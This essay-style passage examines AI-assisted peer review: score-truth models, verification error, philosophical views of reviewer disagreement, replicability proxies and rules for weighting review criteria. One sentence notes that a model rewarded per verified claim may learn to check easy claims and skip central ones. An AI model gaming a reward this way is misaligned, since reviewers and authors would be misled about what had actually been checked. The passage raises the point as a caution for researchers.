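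The third view is that bias and inconsistency are the main problems, so AI should help to calibrate scores and detect unfair reviewers. You and colleagues reply that decisive evidence leaves less room for bias. This is plausible for factual questions. For example, in the experiment with the Nobel laureate's finance manuscript, a reanalysis could have tested whether the data supported the conclusions, regardless of whose name was on the paper. A reanalysis would do less to counter a preference for famous authors when reviewers judge whether a question is important.

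You et al. have interests on both sides of this debate. Gurevych also co-wrote *SciCoQA*, which they cite as evidence that AI can help with verification. Cao and You list an affiliation with CSPaper, the reviewing tool whose makers have evaluated it by its distance from human scores.

### Where the model could go wrong

The model represents a paper's scientific worth as a single number, T, which You and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It also assumes that the proxy error is unrelated to T, which would be false if, for example, reviewers tend to undervalue the best papers because these are unusual. Suppose Var(T) is 1, r is 4 and q is 0.5. Truth-coupling by the second formula is 0.58 when the covariance between the error and quality is zero. It falls to 0.47 if the covariance is −0.5, and rises to 0.67 if better papers also look better than they are, with a covariance of +0.5.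 Knowing q and r is therefore not enough to know how well scores track quality.

The assumption that verification is perfect matters more for the proposal. Suppose that checking a paper gives T plus an independent error of its own, and that this error's variance is s times Var(T). Truth-coupling is then

ρ = (1 + qs + (1 − q)r)^(−1/2)

With r = 4 and s = 1, verifying every paper gives a truth-coupling of 0.71 instead of 1. If s is larger than r, more verification makes the scores worse, so a check is worth adding only if it is more accurate than the judgment it replaces.

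This problem arose in practice at the ICML event, where independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers and reviewers later disproved some of the supposed falsifications. People also don't choose at random which papers to check. Papers with working code and cheap experiments are the easiest to check, so a developer who rewards a model for each verified claim may teach it to pick easy claims and ignore the ones the paper depends on.

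Checking can also become a proxy, as You and colleagues acknowledge when they warn of "verification theater". The ICML 2026 Agent Repro Challenge (2026) awarded two points for fully reproducing or falsifying a claim and one for a toy-scale reproduction. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant JIghomena examined a paper on making language models process long texts. For the experiment, JIghomena gave a small Claude model ten short maths problems as a "proxy metric" and expected two points for it.

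## Whether scientific quality is one thing

You et al. represent a paper's worth as a single number, T, and most of the other targets also assume that such a number exists. Some philosophers of science doubt that it does. If they are right, some of what looks like noise in reviewers' scores is reasonable disagreement, and a model trained to predict reviewers' average score may learn a compromise that no reviewer agrees with.

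### Disagreement without error

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2012) objects to researchers treating peer review like a psychological test, which counts as invalid when raters agree too little. Reviewers do badly by that standard. The reliability of a single reviewer of proposals to the US National Science Foundation was 0.25 in chemical dynamics and 0.37 in economics, compared with about 0.6 for essay markers and about 0.2 for people interpreting Rorschach inkblots.

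The standard makes sense only if all the raters are trying to measure the same thing. Lee gives two reasons why good reviewers might not be. They may have different expertise, as Boudreau also points out, and an editor may even choose them for that reason. They may also share a criterion but apply it differently. For example, two reviewers can both value novelty while one looks for new methods and the other for new findings.

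Lee cites an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely commented on the same points. This fits Lee's account, but it could also happen if hurried reviewers each notice a few of a paper's many faults.

Cortes and Lawrence hoped that separate scores for each criterion would reduce disagreement, but Lee's figures are discouraging. Ratings by reviewers for the Australian Research Council had a reliability of about 0.2 for proposals overall, and only 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology. The reviewers disagreed about how well proposals met each criterion, not just about how to weigh the criteria.

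Disagreement among reviewers may be reasonable during a scientific revolution, when the evidence for rival theories is mixed, but Lee leaves open how much of it is reasonable in ordinary times. Low reliability alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are making mistakes.

### Kuhn's values and Longino's conditions

Lee's argument builds on the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, whose *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* names five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). Scientists share these values but can still reach different conclusions, because the values are imprecise and often conflict.

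Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones by a stationary Earth. Which system was simpler depended on what people counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in both, but Copernicus could explain the general pattern of the motions with one circle per planet instead of two. An AI evaluator aligned to the astronomers of the 1550s could have had good reasons to mark Copernicus down.

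*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects to the word "values" because it suggests that people may choose their criteria freely. The objection is fair. A scientist may care more about scope than simplicity, but one who ignores a contrary experiment is making a mistake.

Kuhn trusted the collective judgment of trained scientists, which might sound like an argument for averaging reviewers' scores. But the scientists in Kuhn's examples argued for decades, while three reviewers may never discuss a paper at all. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), sets out four conditions under which a community's agreement deserves to count as knowledge:

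- The community has public forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
- It has public standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that no consensus comes from power or from excluding dissenters.

Longino thinks even Kuhn's list can be challenged. Some feminist scientists and philosophers value novelty where Kuhn lists consistency with accepted theories, and they also value usefulness for human needs.

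On this account, an AI evaluator has authority only if authors can answer its criticisms and its standards change when the answers are good. A model trained once on old reviews and used without a rebuttal stage fails both conditions, however accurately it predicts the community's past verdicts.

Open criticism can also be biased. Lee and Schunn (2011) point out in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* that giving reasons doesn't protect people's judgments from social influences. A reviewer may sincerely give scientific reasons for a verdict that the author's name influenced.

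### What AI reviewing tools check

Hullman brings this argument to AI review. From 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation, Hullman selected the 23 that explicitly connect something a machine can detect with some aspect of research quality. They propose proxies of four kinds:

| What the proxy concerns | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported results | The authors' code produces the reported numbers; each claim can be traced to evidence |
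| Stability | The result recurs in new data, or under slightly different analyses |
| Valid inference | The authors specified their analysis in advance; the result is statistically significant |
| Novelty and coverage | The work is new compared with earlier research; it cites the important related papers |

Hullman distinguishes two uses of AI checks on papers. Integrity filtering means checking whether a paper is what it is presented as, for instance whether its citations exist and its code produces the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering means judging how much the work is worth as science. Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to integrity filtering, but objects when developers show that a model can detect a signal and then treat that signal as a measure of scientific value.

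### Replicability and robustness as proxies

Researchers use three similar words for different checks. A result is reproducible if repeating the same analysis on the same data produces it again, robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data also produce it, and replicable if it recurs in new data.

Even whether a study replicated depends on the definition. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, gives four success rates from one project that repeated about a hundred psychology studies:

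| Measure of success | Rate |
|---|---|
| The new result was significant in the original direction | 36% |
| The replication team judged it a success | 39% |
| The original effect lay within the new study's 95% interval | 47% |
| The old and new data together gave a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

Tyner and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a later and larger project, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of thirteen measures of success they used.

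A developer who picks one of these measures can make an error that Lee calls "inference by false ascent", in which people redescribe a measure made for one purpose as a general quality, then use it for another purpose. For example, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi trained models on the replication teams' judgments, said that the models predicted "replicability", and suggested using them to improve confidence in findings. For that purpose, some epidemiologists prefer the measure that combines old and new data. The success rate is 39% by the teams' judgments and 68% by the combined measure, so switching measures would change at least 29 of every 100 training labels.

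Hullman adds that replicability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to be true. If a study has only a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, half of its exact replications will fail. And a model trained on the test answers will outscore other models each time someone repeats the comparison.

Robustness is no easier to interpret. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a project in which at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same result as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Hullman warns against reading such a percentage as the probability that a claim is true, because someone chose which analyses to include. Analyses that all use the same faulty measurement can agree and still be wrong. The Center also reports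 that credibility has no single indicator and that different measures of it are only weakly related.

Hullman shows with a simulation that a signal's usefulness depends on the question. In the simulation, a reviewer decides whether to flag a psychology result as fragile. If the question is whether the effect is large enough compared with the noise, flagging every result is right 79.4% of the time. Knowing whether an exact replication succeeded raises accuracy to 86.2%, and also knowing whether the original result was significant raises it to 92.5%.

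If the question is whether the effect goes in the reported direction, flagging nothing is right 78.3% of the time, and neither signal improves on that. A failed replication makes a wrong direction more likely, but still no more likely than a right one, so the best decision is still not to flag. This assumes that missing a wrong direction is as bad as flagging a right one. A reviewer who considered a miss much worse could still benefit from the replication.

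### Stating what a failed rerun shows

Hullman therefore wants developers to state what each signal is supposed to show, and for which decision. Hullman's own example is robustness across analyses. For a failed rerun of the authors' code, the statement might look like this:

| Part of the statement | Failed rerun |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer wants to know | Whether the authors' code and data produce the main reported result |
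| Signal | An AI agent ran the code and did not get that result within a stated tolerance |
| Decision | Ask the authors to fix or explain the problem before reviewers score the paper |
| Assumptions | The agent had the right software and enough computing time, and the tolerance allows for normal variation between runs |
| How the signal can mislead | A missing package stops a sound analysis; faulty code runs perfectly |
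| Likely misreading | Reviewers conclude that the paper's claim is false |
| How authors may adapt | They release a script that prints stored numbers, or no code at all |

The number of papers that fail a reproducibility check depends heavily on how closely the results must match. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) tested papers that had shared both data and code. They reproduced 91% at least approximately but only 77% precisely, so requiring a precise match would flag more than twice as many papers as accepting an approximate one.

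The decision belongs in the statement because many failed reruns may be false alarms. If 95 reruns fail because the code doesn't produce the reported result, and 270 fail because software is missing or the agent stops before finishing, then rejecting every paper that failed would reject 270 papers unfairly. Asking the authors a question instead would take them little effort.

The statement could also lead to a better signal. If 225 of the 270 false alarms were crashes, and all 95 real mismatches came from runs that finished, a tool that ignored crashes would be correct for about 68% of the papers it flagged.

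Such statements are still necessary when human reviewers make the final judgment. Hullman cites evidence that people rely too much on the information a system shows them, especially when they lack the time to check it. Human reviewers face a less strict standard, since they don't write such statements about their own habits, but the stricter one seems fair for a tool that may affect every paper at a conference. A statement only makes the assumptions visible, though, and people still have to decide whether to accept them.

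### A rule for combining values

A conference that can't accept everything also has to compare papers with different strengths. Suppose it ranks three papers on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Novelty | B | C | A |
| Usefulness | C | A | B |

If three papers are ranked on three criteria, A can beat B on two of them, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two. Choosing the paper that wins on more criteria then produces no overall winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes how the philosopher Samir Okasha applied a more general result, Arrow's impossibility theorem, to Kuhn's values and concluded that no rule meeting certain desirable conditions can turn separate rankings into an overall one. Using scores instead of rankings can avoid the problem, but then someone has to decide how many points of novelty equal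 one point of rigour.

Some journals avoid the question by using fewer criteria. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, cites *PLOS ONE*, an online journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether a study is technically sound. Funders with a fixed budget can't do this. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let reviewers weigh its criteria as they saw fit. Across 32,546 applications, a one-point change in the methods score was associated with almost five times as large a change in the overall score as a one-point change in the innovation score.

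Another option is to weight the criteria the same way for every reviewer. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia proposed this in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018). A program learns from all the reviews how reviewers usually turn scores on separate criteria into an overall recommendation, then uses that rule to replace each reviewer's own recommendation. Kitch and Shah developed a more flexible method in *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. At ICLR 2026, a paper's contribution score predicted its overall rating far better than its soundness or presentation score did. In a simplified model of the conference, applying a common rule would change nearly 16% of decisions.

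A common rule is fairer because the outcome depends less on who happens to review a paper. But it overrides reasonable differences in how reviewers weight criteria, along with careless ones. In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) also find a trade-off between some of the formal properties such a rule should have and its ability to capture what most reviewers agree on.

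A rule learned from reviewers reflects how they weigh the criteria, which may not be how they should. Lee argues that a whole community's weights can be biased if they work against the community's own goals. NIH says it wants innovative research, so a rule learned from its reviewers could preserve the weighting that NIH ought to change.

ICLR may already use different standards for different topics. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 papers in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*. Among 2026 papers with an average score near 5, acceptance rates differed by 15 points between topics at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Chance could explain most of this difference, since it would produce a spread of about 17 points with 50 papers per topic and a 30% acceptance rate. A joint test of all the topics over six years provides better evidence and still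 shows an effect (p = 0.028). Xu and colleagues can't tell whether area chairs are correcting for harsh reviewers or changing their standards without noticing, because nobody records the adjustments.

### Telling legitimate disagreement from noise

Some disagreement between reviewers is plainly error, as when they judged the same finance manuscript differently under different authors' names, but most cases are less clear. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sort ten common review criteria by whether reviewers can establish the right answer when they decide. They think reviewers can do this fairly reliably for only one criterion, completeness of reporting. Reviewers' ability to do so is limited for five, including correctness and reproducibility, and absent for four, including novelty and significance. Careless or strategic reviews are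 therefore hard to tell from honest disagreement.

Reviewers can disagree about scientific quality in two different ways. They may disagree about whether a proof is valid, which has a right answer even if no reviewer has time to check it. They may also disagree about whether a new method matters more than a new dataset, and there may be no fact that settles this. Only the second kind of disagreement could remain legitimate once everyone had all the evidence.

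Three tests could help to separate the two:

- **Ask again.** Someone's values should be fairly stable, while slips vary. Suppose two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5, and one reviewer's scores for the same papers a year apart correlate at 0.8. Then 50% of the variation is shared, 30% is stable personal opinion and 20% is passing error, provided that reviewers don't remember their first scores.
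- **Change something irrelevant.** If a verdict depends on the author's name, at least part of the disagreement is bias. This test is necessary because prejudices can be as stable as values.
- **Supply the missing facts.** If two reviewers agree after a rerun or a literature search, they were disagreeing about facts. The discussions between AI safety researchers in *TASTE* suggest that this would resolve many disagreements, but not those about how much novelty matters.

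Disagreement that remains after all three tests may still come from an undiscovered mistake, but a developer would have little reason to average the conflicting judgments. It would make more sense to predict each reasonable view separately, or to judge the reasoning instead of the verdict. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) takes the second approach, arguing that a negative review can be excellent if it is well grounded and responds to the authors' rebuttal. By that standard, two good reviews could reach opposite conclusions.

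Wang and colleagues would instead limit the power of each judgment. A reviewer could criticise a paper, but someone else would have to check whether the evidence supported the criticism before it could become a recommendation. This catches unsupported claims but doesn't resolve disagreements between well-supported views about what matters.

### Who may set the weights

Reviewers know the subject best, but if each one sets the weights, a paper's rating depends on who reviews it. A field could instead agree on common weights, which suits Longino's view that scientific communities should debate their own goals. But established researchers may choose weights that favor the kind of work they already do, which is why Longino's fourth condition matters.

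Funders can directly change how much each criterion counts. Lee reports that NSF told reviewers to consider whether a proposal could transform its field, and that its programme officers may fund innovative proposals with lower overall scores. The officers reported committing only 1% to 3% of their resources to such proposals, although they had the authority to fund more.

The philosopher Julian Reiss gives the public a larger role. Lee explains Reiss's view with price indexes. One index measures how much more income people need to buy the same goods, while another measures how much more they need to stay equally well off, allowing for cheaper substitutes. Neither is the true index, and Reiss thinks the public should decide which purpose a policy serves. Similarly, citizens could reasonably decide that publicly funded medical research should give more weight to usefulness. Their choice of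 weights wouldn't affect whether a trial's statistics are correct, and they wouldn't need to judge that themselves.

If nobody else chooses how to weight the criteria for scientific quality, the developer does. *TIGER*, for example, gives equal weight to all five quality criteria in its idea-writing system. A model trained on overall ICLR ratings learns whatever weights the reviewers used. If evaluators reported each criterion separately, a conference and a health funder could apply different weights to the same assessments, and authors could see which weights had counted against them.
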